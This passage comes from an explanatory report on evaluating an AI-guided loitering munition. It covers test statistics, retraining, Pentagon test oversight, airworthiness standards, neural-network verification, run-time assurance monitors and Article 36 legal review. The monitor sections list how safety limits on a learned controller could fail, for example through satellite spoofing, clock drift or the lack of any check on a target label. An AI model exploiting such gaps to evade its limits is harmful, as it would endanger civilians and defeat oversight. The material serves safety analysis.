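The testers have to choose between these plans in advance. If they start with 2,995 trials and extend the test to 4,740 only after seeing a mistake, a network exactly at the limit has a 7.6% chance of passing instead of 5%. The increase is small, but a programme under pressure could keep extending the test and raise the chance further.

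The bottom row of the table requires too many trials for real flights. At 100 flights a day with one bus per flight, 3 million trials would take 82 years. Two papers from 1993 made this argument about ordinary software. In one, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA considered aircraft systems that must fail no more than about once in a billion hours, or about 114,000 years. They also rejected a popular shortcut, in which separate teams write several versions of a program and engineers multiply the versions' failure rates together, because the versions may fail on the same inputs. Two networks trained on the same pictures of tanks may also fail on the same inputs.

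Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini write in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* that if a system has run for some time without failing, and there is no other evidence about it, the chance that it will run for the same time again without failing is only about one half. So after 3,000 perfect trials, the munition has roughly an even chance of making a mistake in the next 3,000.

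The munition's limit of 1 in 2,000 is high enough to verify by testing. But an army that launches thousands of munitions, each passing dozens of vehicles, may need a much lower rate, as the Patriot batteries did in 2003.

### Why video frames don't count as separate trials

The munition's camera records many frames a second, but frames from the same flight are too similar to count as separate trials. If testers make 60 flights, take 50 frames from each and find no mistakes, they have 3,000 error-free frames but not the 2,995 independent trials they need to rule out an error rate of 1 in 1,000.

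But the frames from one flight show the same bus in the same light. If the network gets one of them right, it will probably get the next one right too. Statisticians describe this with a correlation, which is 0 if the frames are independent and 1 if all the frames from a flight are right or wrong together. To find how many independent trials the frames are worth, they divide by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of frames per flight and ρ is the correlation. If ρ is 0.5, then

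3,000 ÷ (1 + 49 × 0.5) = 3,000 ÷ 25.5 ≈ 118 trials.

After 118 trials without an error, the testers can say with 95% confidence only that the error rate is below 2.5%, a limit 25 times higher than the one they hoped to show.

At this correlation, taking more frames per flight hardly helps, because each flight is worth at most two independent trials. The testers would therefore need about 1,500 flights to rule out a rate of 1 in 1,000. Flights can also be correlated with each other, for instance if they all use the same three buses on the same range.

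The calculation is approximate, and ρ is hard to know because testers who have seen no mistakes can't measure how mistakes cluster. They could use a figure from an earlier version of the network that did make some, or they could assume the worst case, a correlation of 1. In that case the 60 flights count as 60 trials, and the limit rises to 4.9%.

### Conditions outside the test

All these figures assume that the test resembles the use. Suppose the testers properly show, over summer, that the error rate is below 1 in 1,000. The army then makes a fifth of its flights in snow, where the network mistakes 5% of buses for tanks. Even if the summer rate is right at the limit, the overall rate is

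0.8 × 0.001 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.0108,

or nearly 11 times the limit. More summer flights would make the summer figure more precise without revealing anything about snow.

Simulation can supply conditions that are rare, dangerous or out of season. DOT&E considers it necessary because live tests across all combat scenarios are not feasible. A computer could draw 3 million buses in snow and show them to the network. But this would measure the network's error rate on drawn buses, and the network may respond to details of real snow that the drawing program leaves out. DOT&E therefore wants testers to compare the simulation's predictions with the results of physical tests. For the munition, they could use the simulator to predict the results of 60 real flights, then compare the predictions with what happened. If the flights took place in summer, good agreement would still be weak evidence that the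 simulator represents snow accurately.

The manual also names combinatorial testing, a way to choose test conditions so that interactions between them are tested. Suppose four conditions matter (ground, light, distance and what hides the vehicle) and each has three possible values. That makes 81 combinations, but the nine below include every possible pair of values from different conditions.

| Ground | Light | Distance | Cover |
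|---|---|---|---|
| Grass | Noon | 500 m | None |
| Grass | Overcast | 1 km | Netting |
| Grass | Dusk | 2 km | Smoke |
| Sand | Noon | 1 km | Smoke |
| Sand | Overcast | 2 km | None |
| Sand | Dusk | 500 m | Netting |
| Snow | Noon | 2 km | Netting |
| Snow | Overcast | 500 m | Smoke |
| Snow | Dusk | 1 km | None |

The seventh row should reveal a failure that occurs whenever there is netting in snow. If the network fails only on netting in snow at dusk, none of the nine rows will reveal it, and testers would need a larger set that covers every combination of three conditions. The method also cannot find a problem with rain, because rain isn't in the table. It gives no error rates, since one flight per row is only nine trials.

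Dataset-similarity measures help testers judge whether they used the right test pictures. The Department of Defense suggests measuring how much the test data differ from the training data, and how well they match the place where troops will use the system. A test set very close to the training set mostly checks what the network has memorised, while one very different from battlefield conditions may be difficult for irrelevant reasons. The results depend on which features the tester compares. If the network has learned to recognise mud but the tester compares only weather and distance, two datasets can look well matched and still give a misleading result.

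### What retraining does to the evidence

A test measures one particular set of weights. After developers retrain the munition's network, the 5,990 failure-free trials that supported its safety case are evidence about a network the army no longer uses. The trials are still relevant because the new network probably resembles the old one, but nobody can say how relevant without testing again. The manual warns that even training twice on the same data can produce different models.

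Directive 3000.09 requires further testing when a weapon changes after its operational test, to check that it still works as intended and that its safety features have not degraded. This includes regression testing, in which testers rerun earlier tests to check that what worked before still works. The directive calls for automated tools where feasible. The manual requires test plans to state when, how and how often developers train the model, and to identify the regression tests that follow.

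Much of the retesting for a vehicle recogniser can be quick, because testers can run the new network on every picture from earlier flights in an afternoon. However, those pictures can't show what the sensor would have captured if the new network had steered the munition differently, so some new flights are necessary.

Stored pictures also become less useful as a test once developers act on the results. If testers report that the network fails on yellow buses at dusk, the developers will rightly add pictures of yellow buses at dusk to the training data. The old test pictures of yellow buses are then a poor measure of whether the problem is gone. The manual suggests, but does not require, that the independent dataset grow over time, which would help if there is funding for flights to collect new pictures.

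Repeated attempts create another weakness. Suppose developers submit 20 versions in turn, and every one of them is exactly at the error limit. Each has a 5% chance of passing by luck, so if each version gets fresh trials, the chance that at least one passes is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%.

Test reports should include the number of versions that failed before one passed, because an approver who sees only the passing version's results would have no reason to doubt them.

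These problems get worse as updates get faster, but militaries have good reasons to update quickly. An enemy can weld a new kind of cage onto its tanks within days. Directive 3000.09 also requires developers to show before fielding that they can reprogram a weapon quickly to correct unintended behaviour. If retraining takes two days and testing takes two months, troops must either keep using an outdated network while they wait or accept one that nobody has properly tested. Lugo and Davis (2026), in *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, similarly ask whether the Pentagon's process for buying software is ready for AI systems, which depend on data and models that keep changing.

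A reasonable compromise would be to match the amount of retesting to the change. After routine retraining, testers could rerun the stored pictures and make a few dozen flights, while a new type of target would require the full set of trials. The army could first release a new network in mode A, where an operator has seen each target. Small updates would still have much less evidence behind them than the original network had, and many of them could add up to a large change.

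Monitoring can catch some of what the retests miss. The Department of Defense tells testers to support automatic alerts, timely detection of data drift, and a way to restore an earlier version if problems appear. Measuring the network's accuracy in war is difficult because often nobody learns what the munition hit. It is easier to monitor whether incoming pictures still resemble the training pictures. This check would probably detect the change in the pictures when snow first falls, but it might miss a new model of bus.

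### Why the Pentagon wants to test faster

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth describes military AI as a race. In a January 2026 speech, quoted in NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), he called it unacceptable that staffing and committee cycles take "months and years". His argument has some merit, since soldiers waiting for a weapon must fight with what they have, and in a war against drones, a network that arrives six months late may be useless.

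DOT&E wants to reduce or eliminate the separation between contractor, developmental and operational testing, so that testers can collect useful data earlier and find faults while they are cheap to fix. This is sensible for most equipment, but for a learned component it conflicts with the rule about withholding data, because contractors' test pictures may already have influenced the network. Combined tests could still work if somebody keeps track of which pictures the developers have seen.

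Hegseth also cut DOT&E, the office that oversees the tests. Congress created it in 1983 after scandals that included malfunctioning M16 rifles in Vietnam, according to a letter from critics in Congress (Senator Warren's office, 2026). In May 2025, Hegseth ordered its staff reduced from 94 people to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader (Military Times, *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader*, 2025). He said a review had found redundant and non-essential work. Bloomberg Government's *Hegseth Cuts Staff at Pentagon's Independent Test Office* (2025) reported that he also said the change would save $300 million a year.

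A year later, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the congressional auditors who had investigated the Patriot failure under an earlier name, examined the effects. Its *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) found that the reorganisation had streamlined some processes, but that the remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programmes. According to the audit figures in the letter from Senator Warren's office, authorised civilian posts, including vacant ones, fell from 126 to 30, and the number of programmes under oversight fell from 265 to 173. Several factors contributed to the drop in programmes, so the staff cuts may not explain all of it.

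The reorganisation also ended support from the contractor that managed the central test data, and staff told the auditors that the lack of access to the data hampered their work for about two months. Such a gap could be especially harmful for a learned component, because testers need the old data to check each new version.

The services can still test their own weapons despite the cuts. Former officials quoted in Defense One's *Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon's testing-oversight office* (2025) said that the office's second opinions might get worse but that safety might not suffer. GAO was concerned that weapons could reach troops with "undocumented shortfalls", which is harder to rule out when fewer people outside the service read the test reports. The munition could miss this oversight entirely if the army bought it through the middle tier of acquisition, a route for rapid prototyping and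 fielding. As of February 2026, only 15 of roughly 110 programmes on that route were on DOT&E's oversight list.

Congress has found it hard to judge the trade-off. It asked for a report on how the reorganisation affected testing, but the office missed the deadline and still had not submitted the report by May 2026, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). By 31 July, DOT&E's unclassified annual reports had also disappeared from its website.

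### How practice compares with the rules

GAO thinks the Pentagon can have both speed and good testing. Its *Weapon Systems Testing* (December 2025) compared Pentagon policy with the methods of companies that bring complex products to market quickly. Those companies involve testers early, test repeatedly in small steps, use digital models, and keep asking users for feedback. The Pentagon's policies for software and urgent purchases included some of these practices, but its policies for major programmes and the middle tier, which account for most weapons spending, largely did not.

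The Pentagon and the services agreed with seven of GAO's 13 recommendations, partly agreed with five, and rejected one, which called for the Navy to require agreements on getting feedback from users. All 13 were still open in March 2026. Some of the planned revisions will not be finished until the end of 2027 or January 2028, by which time developers could have retrained the munition's network dozens of times.

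*Artificial Intelligence*, a separate GAO audit published on 14 October 2026, reviewed how the Pentagon carries out its guidance on responsible AI. The department reported 378 uses of AI at the time. The auditors surveyed officials from ten projects, some of which identify targets automatically. NPR reported that six of the ten had identified risks in using their systems in the field. Four said that their project's requirements did not align with the department's responsible-AI tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment.

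The answers about monitoring are worrying, even though only ten projects were sampled, some at an early stage, and the tenets come from a memo that is not binding in the way the test manual is. Monitoring has to make up for whatever testers could not cover before fielding. The division responsible for this guidance had filled only three of its ten authorised posts, and GAO thought it unlikely to fill the rest. The Pentagon agreed to address the staffing problem and clarify who is responsible for what, but had done neither by 22 October.

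The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank, argues in *Safe and Effective* (2025) that officials should turn principles such as "equitable" into measures that testers can assess. It also wants the Pentagon to provide common, validated simulation tools so that each programme needn't build its own. A shared model of how tanks look in snow would be useful to many programmes besides the munition's, although an error in it would mislead all of them.

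CNAS also recommends that contracts require companies to disclose which parts of a system use AI, because testers may otherwise miss a learned component. A tester who thinks the munition's tracking software is hand-written might check it with a few well-chosen cases instead of the thousands it needs.

CNAS's most direct proposal for saving time is to adapt test-range safety rules to uncrewed systems, since many of the rules exist to protect a crew. The aim is to let testers work more efficiently, which could make a large number of flights more affordable. The rules would still have to protect everyone nearby, as the Navy's drone-boat accidents showed.

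## Certifying aircraft, proving properties and limiting the component at run time

Somebody must judge a munition safe to fly before test crews can fly it or troops can launch it. For aircraft, this judgment is called airworthiness approval, and it relies on software checks that a neural network cannot pass. Engineers can partly compensate by proving mathematically that the network never does certain things, or by surrounding it with simpler software that overrides the network when it reaches a limit.

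### How military airworthiness approval works

Civil regulators decide whether airliners are airworthy, while militaries generally decide for their own aircraft. In the United States, each service has an airworthiness authority that starts from the Department of Defense's *Airworthiness Certification Criteria* (MIL-HDBK-516C, 2014). The handbook's chapters cover subjects such as structures, engines, software and the carrying of weapons. The authority uses it to define an aircraft's certification basis, the list of criteria the design must meet. The developer supplies evidence for each item, and the authority can approve flight with restrictions, such as those that kept Britain's Chinook Mk 3 above 500 feet. The handbook applies to crewed and uncrewed aircraft, but the Department of Defense calls it guidance that cannot be cited as a requirement.

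An earlier edition, the Department of Defense's *MIL-HDBK-516A*, describes its criteria as qualitative and refers readers to service guides and civil regulations for details. The civil standard for software is DO-178C. LDRA, a company that sells software-testing tools, says military manufacturers often use it in contracts because their suppliers already know it from civil work, although military verification practices are not identical.

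The US civil regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), accepts DO-178C as a way to get aircraft software approved. The FAA's *AC 20-115D* tells developers to satisfy every objective for the software's level. That level depends on the worst effect a failure could have.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | Code coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Many deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 71 | MC/DC |
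| B | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 69 | Decision |
| C | Much more work for the crew, possibly injuries | 62 | Statement |
| D | Slightly more work for the crew, or inconvenience | 26 | None |
| E | No effect on safety | 0 | None |

EASA has no legal power over military aircraft in Europe, so each country approves its own. The Airbus engineers De Cacqueray, Ribas de Amaral and Capdevila Llompart explain in *Overview of Initiatives Suitable for Learning Assurance of AI-Based Military Products* that the European Defence Agency has written common criteria that link military and civil standards. They think EASA's specifications for AI may not be enough for military aircraft, which also have to work in combat.

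Airworthiness covers only part of what could go wrong with the munition. An authority would want evidence that it will not fall on the soldiers who launched it. But if the munition flies as designed and hits a bus, that is arguably not an airworthiness failure.

### The planned standard for machine learning

Since 2019, a joint committee of two standards bodies, SAE International and EUROCAE, has been working on how to certify AI in aircraft. Its planned standard for machine learning is called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) outlines the seventh draft, which covers only supervised-learning models that stop learning before they enter service. Developers can use it only for functions that the hazard assessment puts at level C or below, which excludes levels A and B. The draft also leaves out cybersecurity and human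 factors.

The munition's network meets the first two conditions, since its weights are frozen. But it could kill everyone on a bus, which would put it at level A or B in civil aircraft certification. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer report in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that there is no agreement yet on guidance for those levels.

The standard is also late. The committee aimed to publish it in June 2026, after a first ballot produced about 1,800 comments. In late October, EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed it as a draft with a target of 31 December, and no final version appears to be public as of early December. The first issue will not help with experimental AI pilots that developers have trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. A report on that method is due in mid-2027.

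Bezzecchi and colleagues also describe a disagreement over the standard, with the FAA concerned that it concentrates on how developers build a model and not enough on the finished model. The FAA wants requirements for measurable characteristics, such as the expected error, how much the output changes when the input changes slightly, and whether the data cover every valid input. The criticism is fair because two teams can follow the same process and get networks of very different quality.

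In November 2025, EASA proposed general standards for AI that assists people or works with them. Comments closed in March 2026, and the agency had not published its responses by September, according to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026). A second proposal will apply these standards to particular areas of aviation. In June 2026, EASA released a draft concept paper that adds reinforcement learning and systems that operate with no person present (EASA, 2026). EASA intends at first to refuse learned components at levels A and B.

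A few learned components have already gone through parts of these processes. Collins Aerospace, one of whose employees co-wrote *Finding Common Ground*, agreed with the FAA on what evidence the agency would accept for a small neural network that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots. The network is level D because the pilot decides whether to follow its advice. Engineers could also compare its outputs with correct answers from the slower conventional algorithm it replaced, whereas the munition's developers have neither a pilot to review the output nor an existing algorithm to check it against.

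De Cacqueray and colleagues apply the draft process to a hypothetical military network that finds the receiving aircraft in pictures from a refuelling tanker's cameras. The network must work in clear and cloudy skies. They refine this requirement into four lighting conditions, such as a cloudy morning, and require each to make up a quarter of the pictures in the main datasets, which a reviewer can check by counting. Another requirement covers flights over sea and desert, so a tanker over forest would be outside the approval. The process makes such gaps visible but doesn't show how the network would behave in them.

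### How to prove something about a network

Formal verification means proving that a system has a stated property for every input in some range, including inputs that nobody has tried. A network with one input, x, and two neurons is enough to show the idea:

y = max(0, x) − max(0, x − 1).

The function max(0, ·) is a ReLU, a common choice for the simple fixed function in each layer. It outputs zero for negative numbers and leaves positive ones unchanged. Suppose the requirement is that y must never exceed 1. Testers could try a million values of x and still wonder about the rest, but a proof needs only three cases:

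- If x is below 0, both neurons output 0, so y = 0.
- If x is between 0 and 1, only the first neuron is on, so y = x.
- If x is above 1, both are on, so y = x − (x − 1) = 1.

Large networks have too many cases to check this way. A network with 300 ReLUs, each either on or off, could have 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 2 followed by 90 zeros.

*Reluplex* (2017) introduced a tool that avoids most of them. It searches for an input that violates the property, here one that makes y greater than 1. At first it lets the input and output of a ReLU disagree, which leaves a much easier problem of linear equations and inequalities. It then repairs the disagreements one by one, and splits a ReLU into "on" and "off" cases only when the repairs keep failing. If the search runs out of possibilities without finding such an input, the property holds. If it finds one, developers can study that specific failure.

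### The ACAS Xu proofs

The main test of Reluplex was a prototype of ACAS Xu, the version of the ACAS X collision-avoidance system for uncrewed aircraft. The prototype had 45 networks, each with 300 ReLUs in six layers. The five inputs were the distance and direction to the other aircraft, its relative heading, and the speed of each aircraft. The five outputs were scores for "clear of conflict" and for weak or strong turns to the left or right. The system advised the option with the lowest score.

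One property was that the network advises a strong right turn if an intruder is near and approaching from the left. It applies when the intruder is 250 to 400 feet away, between 0.2 and 0.4 radians (11 to 23 degrees) to the left, and flying in almost exactly the opposite direction, with speeds in equally specific ranges. The proof covers every combination of values within these ranges.

| Property | Networks checked | Result | Total computing time |
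|---|---|---|---|
| Intruder near and approaching from the left: advise a strong right turn | 1 | Proved | 5.4 hours |
| Intruder straight ahead and approaching: never advise "clear of conflict" | 42 | Proved for all 42 | 7.8 hours |
| Intruder far enough away: advise "clear of conflict" | 1 | Proved | 50 hours |
| Large height difference, last advice "weak left": repeat it or advise "clear of conflict" | 1 | False, with a counterexample | 11 hours |
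| Large height difference: never advise a strong turn | 1 | No answer before time ran out | – |

The counterexample is as useful as the proofs, since random tests could easily have missed it. The time needed is hard to plan for because similar questions about networks of the same size took anywhere from minutes to days to answer.

These networks were about ten times larger than earlier methods could analyse. By 2018 another tool, ReluVal, was about 200 times faster than Reluplex on average. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) extends the approach to convolutional networks, which are widely used for images. Newer tools can analyse image networks with many thousands of neurons, but mostly to answer narrow questions about small changes to one picture.

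*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (2021) points out that proving properties of the network like those in the table does not prove that aircraft will avoid colliding. Each property concerns the network's advice at one moment, but whether two aircraft collide depends on a series of advice, how quickly each aircraft turns, and what the intruder does meanwhile.

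### Why nobody can prove that a network recognises tanks

Proving a property of a network requires one formula for the inputs the property covers and another for the acceptable outputs. Engineers can write both for "never turns towards the intruder", because the intruder's direction is an input to the network and the turn is an output. For "recognises a tank", the output formula is easy to write, since the score for "tank" must be the highest. But nobody can write the input formula, because there is no complete definition of a tank in pixels, which is why a network is needed to find tanks.

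Developers may still be able to prove that small changes to an individual picture will not change the network's label for it. For a picture of a tank in which each pixel has a brightness from 0 to 255, they might prove that the label stays the same as long as no pixel changes by more than 2. This would help against slight camera noise, but moving the camera half a metre or adding a camouflage net can change thousands of pixels by much more than 2. The proof also does not show that the label is correct. If the network labels a bus as a tank, the same method might prove that small pixel changes will not alter that label.

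### How run-time assurance works

Run-time assurance leaves the complex component unverified and limits what it can make the aircraft do. Such a system has an unverified controller, which may be a neural network, a verified backup controller, a monitor and a switch. Many times a second, they go through the same steps:

1. The unverified controller proposes a command, such as a left turn.
2. The monitor calculates where the aircraft would be after following the command for a moment.
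3. The monitor checks whether the backup could still keep the aircraft within its limits from there.
4. If it could, the switch lets the command through. If not, the backup takes over until the danger has passed.

The third step matters because a monitor that waits for the aircraft to break a limit acts too late. Suppose the munition is flying at 30 metres a second straight towards the edge of its permitted area, and the backup's only move is a turn at a 45-degree bank. The radius of that turn is

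v² ÷ (g × tan 45°) = 900 ÷ 9.8 ≈ 92 metres.

The munition covers another 30 metres in the second it takes to bank. If the monitor checks twice a second, the munition flies 15 metres between checks, and its estimated position may be wrong by 20 metres. The backup therefore has to take over at least 157 metres before the edge, and earlier in a tailwind. Ordinary methods can verify this because each number traces to a requirement and the code is short.

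The best-known system of this kind, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, protects human pilots. The US Air Force began fitting it to its F-16 fighters in 2014. The system compares the aircraft's predicted path with a stored map of the terrain. If the pilot is about to run out of room to avoid the ground, it rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up, then hands back control. It works whether the pilot has blacked out or is looking at a target, because it does not depend on the reason for the dive. It has to wait until almost the last moment, since fighter pilots often fly low on purpose and would switch off a system that kept interrupting them.

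Verifying the backup can be difficult too. The Black-Box Simplex design removes the need to do so by having the backup produce a whole sequence of commands, which the monitor checks in simulation. If a new sequence fails the check, the aircraft follows the last one that passed. In simulated flights with several aircraft, the system stayed safe even when both the main controller and the backup were faulty. The safety guarantee depends on the monitor and its model of how the aircraft moves.

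Another version adjusts commands instead of switching controllers. It uses a control barrier function, a formula that reduces how fast the aircraft may move towards a limit as it gets closer. For example, the maximum rate of descent in metres per second could be half the aircraft's height in metres above a minimum altitude. The aircraft could then descend at up to 50 metres per second when it is 100 metres above the minimum, at up to 5 when it is 10 metres above, and not at all once it reaches the minimum. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) describes putting such functions on a real jet, the X-62A.

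### Learned pilots on the X-62A

The X-62A is a two-seat F-16 that the US Air Force modified so that its flight computer can imitate other aircraft or hand control to experimental software. In December 2022, programs that choose the aircraft's manoeuvres, called AI agents, flew it in 12 tests over 16 days, according to Edwards Air Force Base's *DOD artificial intelligence agents successfully pilot fighter jet*. Lockheed Martin reports that in less than a year the teams made over 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software across 21 test flights and staged the first dogfight between an AI agent and a human pilot.

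That is nearly 5,000 changed lines per flight. The usual civil method would require developers to link every changed line to a requirement and test it again before the next flight. The X-62A team could instead change an agent and fly it again within hours without airworthiness problems. An official quoted by the Air Force Research Laboratory attributes this to the aircraft's "safety trip" system. The Air Current reports that this system monitors over 200 limits and that its core dates from the late 1990s. Engineers had thus checked the part that kept the aircraft safe long before anyone trained the agents.

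FlightGlobal reports that a safety pilot is always aboard when the X-62A flies autonomously, and that the two safety pilots in the dogfight trials never had to intervene. This is encouraging, but the sample is small. Even if nobody had intervened in any of the 21 flights, the true intervention rate could plausibly have been as high as 13% of flights.

Agents took on more tasks in later trials. In one series, an agent used an infrared sensor to carry out 27 intercepts over eight flights, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Edwards AFB upgrades X-62 VISTA into open autonomy testbed with live sensors*. Another trial combined an outside company's agent with stricter safety rules that enforced operating limits set by the user, the Air Force Test Center reports. In tests of an agent for evading missiles, pilots could again disengage it, according to The Aviationist (2026). Limits on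 speed, height and acceleration can keep an intercept safe for the X-62A, but they do not prevent the agent from intercepting the wrong aircraft.

### Drone wingmen

The US Air Force's new Collaborative Combat Aircraft are uncrewed jets meant to fly with crewed fighters, so nobody is aboard to take over. The first two designs, General Atomics' YFQ-42A and Anduril's YFQ-44A, first flew in 2025. In June 2026 the Air Force awarded production contracts and picked six companies to supply mission-autonomy software (Ryan, 2026, *Air Force Awards Uncrewed Fighter Contracts*). By the end of July the first Anduril aircraft had left its production line in Ohio and General Atomics had begun manufacturing (Ryan, 2026, *Air Force CCA Aircraft Move Into Early Production*). The Air Force now plans to have at least 500 by 2032 (Trevithick, 2026, *Fleet Of At Least 500 Collaborative Combat Aircraft By 2032*).

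Buying the mission software separately could allow the same arrangement as on the X-62A. Engineers would verify the flight controls by conventional methods, and the mission software, which may include learned components, would send commands that the flight controls could reject. The Air Force could then update the mission software often without recertifying the whole aircraft. Little is public about how much of this software is learned or which limits apply to it.

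Singsit (2026) reported on 2 December 2026, in *YFQ-42 CCA launches AIM-120 from internal bay*, that one of the wingmen had launched an air-to-air missile in a test. Such a launch is evidence that the aircraft can carry and release the weapon safely. Whether its software can be trusted to find targets is a separate question that requires the same kind of trials as the munition's network.

### What a monitor can enforce on the munition

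The munition's designers could give it a monitor with several limits.

| Limit | What the monitor measures | How the check could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Stay inside the marked area | Position | An enemy jams or fakes the satellite signal |
| Stop searching after 20 minutes | Time | The clock drifts, as the Patriot's did |
| Stay above a minimum altitude until the dive | Height above the ground | The terrain map is wrong |
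| Attack only the right model of tank | No simple measurement exists | The monitor has nothing to compare the label with |

For the first three, the monitor can compare a measurement with a number, and a backup routine can turn the munition around, climb or end the flight. For the fourth, the backup is to break off the dive, which the munition can always do, but it is hard to know when it should. The F-16's system can measure the distance to the ground without relying on the pilot, whereas the munition cannot identify a vehicle without relying on a recogniser.

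Designers could add a second network to check the first, but it might make the same mistakes. A hand-written check on size would be easier to verify. If a laser measures the distance as 1,000 metres and the vehicle spans an angle of 0.012 radians in the picture, its visible length is about 12 metres. That is too long for the hull of a tank, so the monitor could block the attack. This would protect many buses seen from the side. A bus seen from the front is only about 2.5 metres wide and would pass the check, as would many trucks from any angle. The check also depends on software finding the edges of the vehicle in the picture, which may require a learned component.

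The monitor could therefore improve the munition's safety rating under Military Standard 882E for hazards such as leaving the area, but not for attacking the wrong vehicle inside it. Limits can still reduce how often that happens. The safety case for mode B assumed 20 civilian vehicles in each search area and allowed the network to mistake 1 in 2,000 of them for the tank. If the officer marks a smaller area with only five, the network's error rate can be four times higher, at 1 in 500, without making each search more dangerous. An officer can mark such an area in open country, but even a small area of a town may contain hundreds of vehicles, and their occupants' safety then depends mostly on what the network has learned to classify as a tank.

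## Legal review of weapons that contain learned components

A munition that flies safely and does well in tests can still be illegal to use, so lawyers check for this in a legal review. The main duty to conduct these reviews comes from Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that extends the Geneva Conventions. The article requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether using it would break international law "in some or all circumstances".

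In *A Guide to the Legal Review of New Weapons*, written for the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), Lawand (2006) explains that legal review aims to keep out weapons that would always be illegal and to restrict those that would be illegal only in some circumstances. The restrictions matter more for the loitering munition, since an army could lawfully use it in some places but not others.

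### Who has to review weapons

More than 170 states are parties to the Protocol, but fewer than 20 are known to review new weapons (Buchan, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*). Buchan takes the second figure from a 2019 article in The Strategist, *Keeping up with conflict*, so it may be out of date. It may also miss some states, because the Protocol does not require them to publish their reviews. Article 36 (2016), a campaign group named after the rule, says that no international body checks compliance and that there are no established standards for a review. A government could approve the munition based only on the manufacturer's marketing material, and other governments might never find out.

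By 2006, Australia, Belgium, the Netherlands, Norway, Sweden and the United States had given the ICRC the documents that set up their review procedures. Britain and France said they reviewed weapons under internal instructions, which they did not share.

The United States is not a party to the Protocol, but it set up formal reviews in 1974, three years before the treaty was adopted. Pentagon policy requires them, and Directive 3000.09 calls for one before formal development and another before fielding. Other laws of war still bind the United States, and reviews are a practical way to avoid breaking them. But the US government denies that Article 36 is customary law, which binds states through general practice even if they have not signed a treaty. On that view, it could narrow or end its reviews without breaching an international duty to hold them. Israel, also outside the Protocol, praises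 reviews but does not call them a customary duty.

The ICRC argues that the duty also follows from the obligation to ensure respect for international humanitarian law, which governs armed conflict. Buchan agrees that this obligation requires every state to check a weapon before fielding it, but argues that, unlike Article 36, it does not require a review during early study and development. The difference matters for a learned component because a lawyer who first sees the munition just before fielding can still restrict its use, but by then changing the training pictures is expensive.

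States also choose who does the review, which can be a committee, a single official or even a commander with a legal adviser. Buchan doubts that commanders in the field would have the technical knowledge to review complex AI, or access to experts who have it.

### Whether the weapon is banned outright

A reviewer can start with the treaties that ban particular weapons, such as chemical weapons, blinding lasers and, for the many states that have joined the ban, anti-personnel mines. The evidence is mostly a technical description of the warhead, fuze and sensors. None of these treaties bans the munition's ordinary explosive warhead, and its network makes little difference here. But the reviewer should ask what the munition does when its battery runs low. If it lands and then explodes when somebody walks up to it, it could count as an anti-personnel mine.

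Next, the reviewer asks whether the weapon is indiscriminate by nature. Under the Protocol, an attack is indiscriminate if its weapon cannot be directed at a specific military objective, or if its effects cannot be limited as the law requires. The answer depends heavily on the network, so the reviewer needs to know how often it finds the right tank and how often it mistakes other vehicles for one in the conditions where the army intends to use the weapon. The size of the blast and the reliability of the abort button also matter.

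A munition would be indiscriminate if its network picked vehicles at random, even if it dived accurately onto the ones it picked. If the network mistook 1 civilian vehicle in 2,000 for a tank, the munition would probably pass, at least for use in open country. The law sets no acceptable error rate between these extremes. Weapons rarely fail at this stage, because one realistic lawful use is usually enough to show that a weapon is not illegal by nature.

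The law also bans weapons that cause superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering, meaning harm to combatants that serves no military purpose. The evidence for such harm is mainly medical, such as the wounds that the warhead's fragments cause. Retraining the network would not change those wounds, but it could change who suffers them if developers taught the network to attack people as well as tanks.

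### The conditions under which it is lawful

Most of the reviewer's work on the munition concerns the rules for attacks. Attackers must distinguish military targets from civilians, take feasible precautions, and refrain from an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage. These duties fall on people, not machines. In mode A, the operator can apply them to the vehicle on the screen. In mode B, the commander has to apply them before launch to every attack the munition might make in the marked area, which requires estimating how often it will hit the wrong thing there.

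A recognition rate measured in open desert is a poor basis for such an estimate in a town, where the error rate could be many times higher. Vehicles in the desert stand apart against a plain background, but in a town walls hide parts of them, and some are of types that the desert tests never included.

Even if the error rate stayed the same, the results would be worse in a town than in a desert. At one false match per 2,000 civilian vehicles, 400 searches of a desert area with 5 civilian vehicles would produce about one false match, while 400 searches of a town with 600 civilian vehicles would produce about 120. A wrong attack in a town is also more likely to hurt people nearby.

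The reviewer could therefore approve mode B for open country and forbid it in towns. Buchan argues that a review should work this way, helping commanders understand how they can use a complex technology lawfully. Governments have discussed similar limits in a United Nations Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS). The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a December draft, lists limits on the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks.

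Engineers can turn some of these limits into requirements on the munition.

| Legal condition | Requirement on the munition | Evidence for the reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Only in open country | The launch software refuses a search area that overlaps a town on its map | Tests with overlapping areas, and the date of the map |
| Only while the count of civilian vehicles is recent | The search ends 30 minutes after the reconnaissance picture | Tests of the timer, including delayed launches |
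| Only one model of tank | No other label can start an attack | Review of the attack rule, and the network's rate of false matches |
| Only in daylight | The munition ends its search when the light falls below a set level | Flights on both sides of that level |

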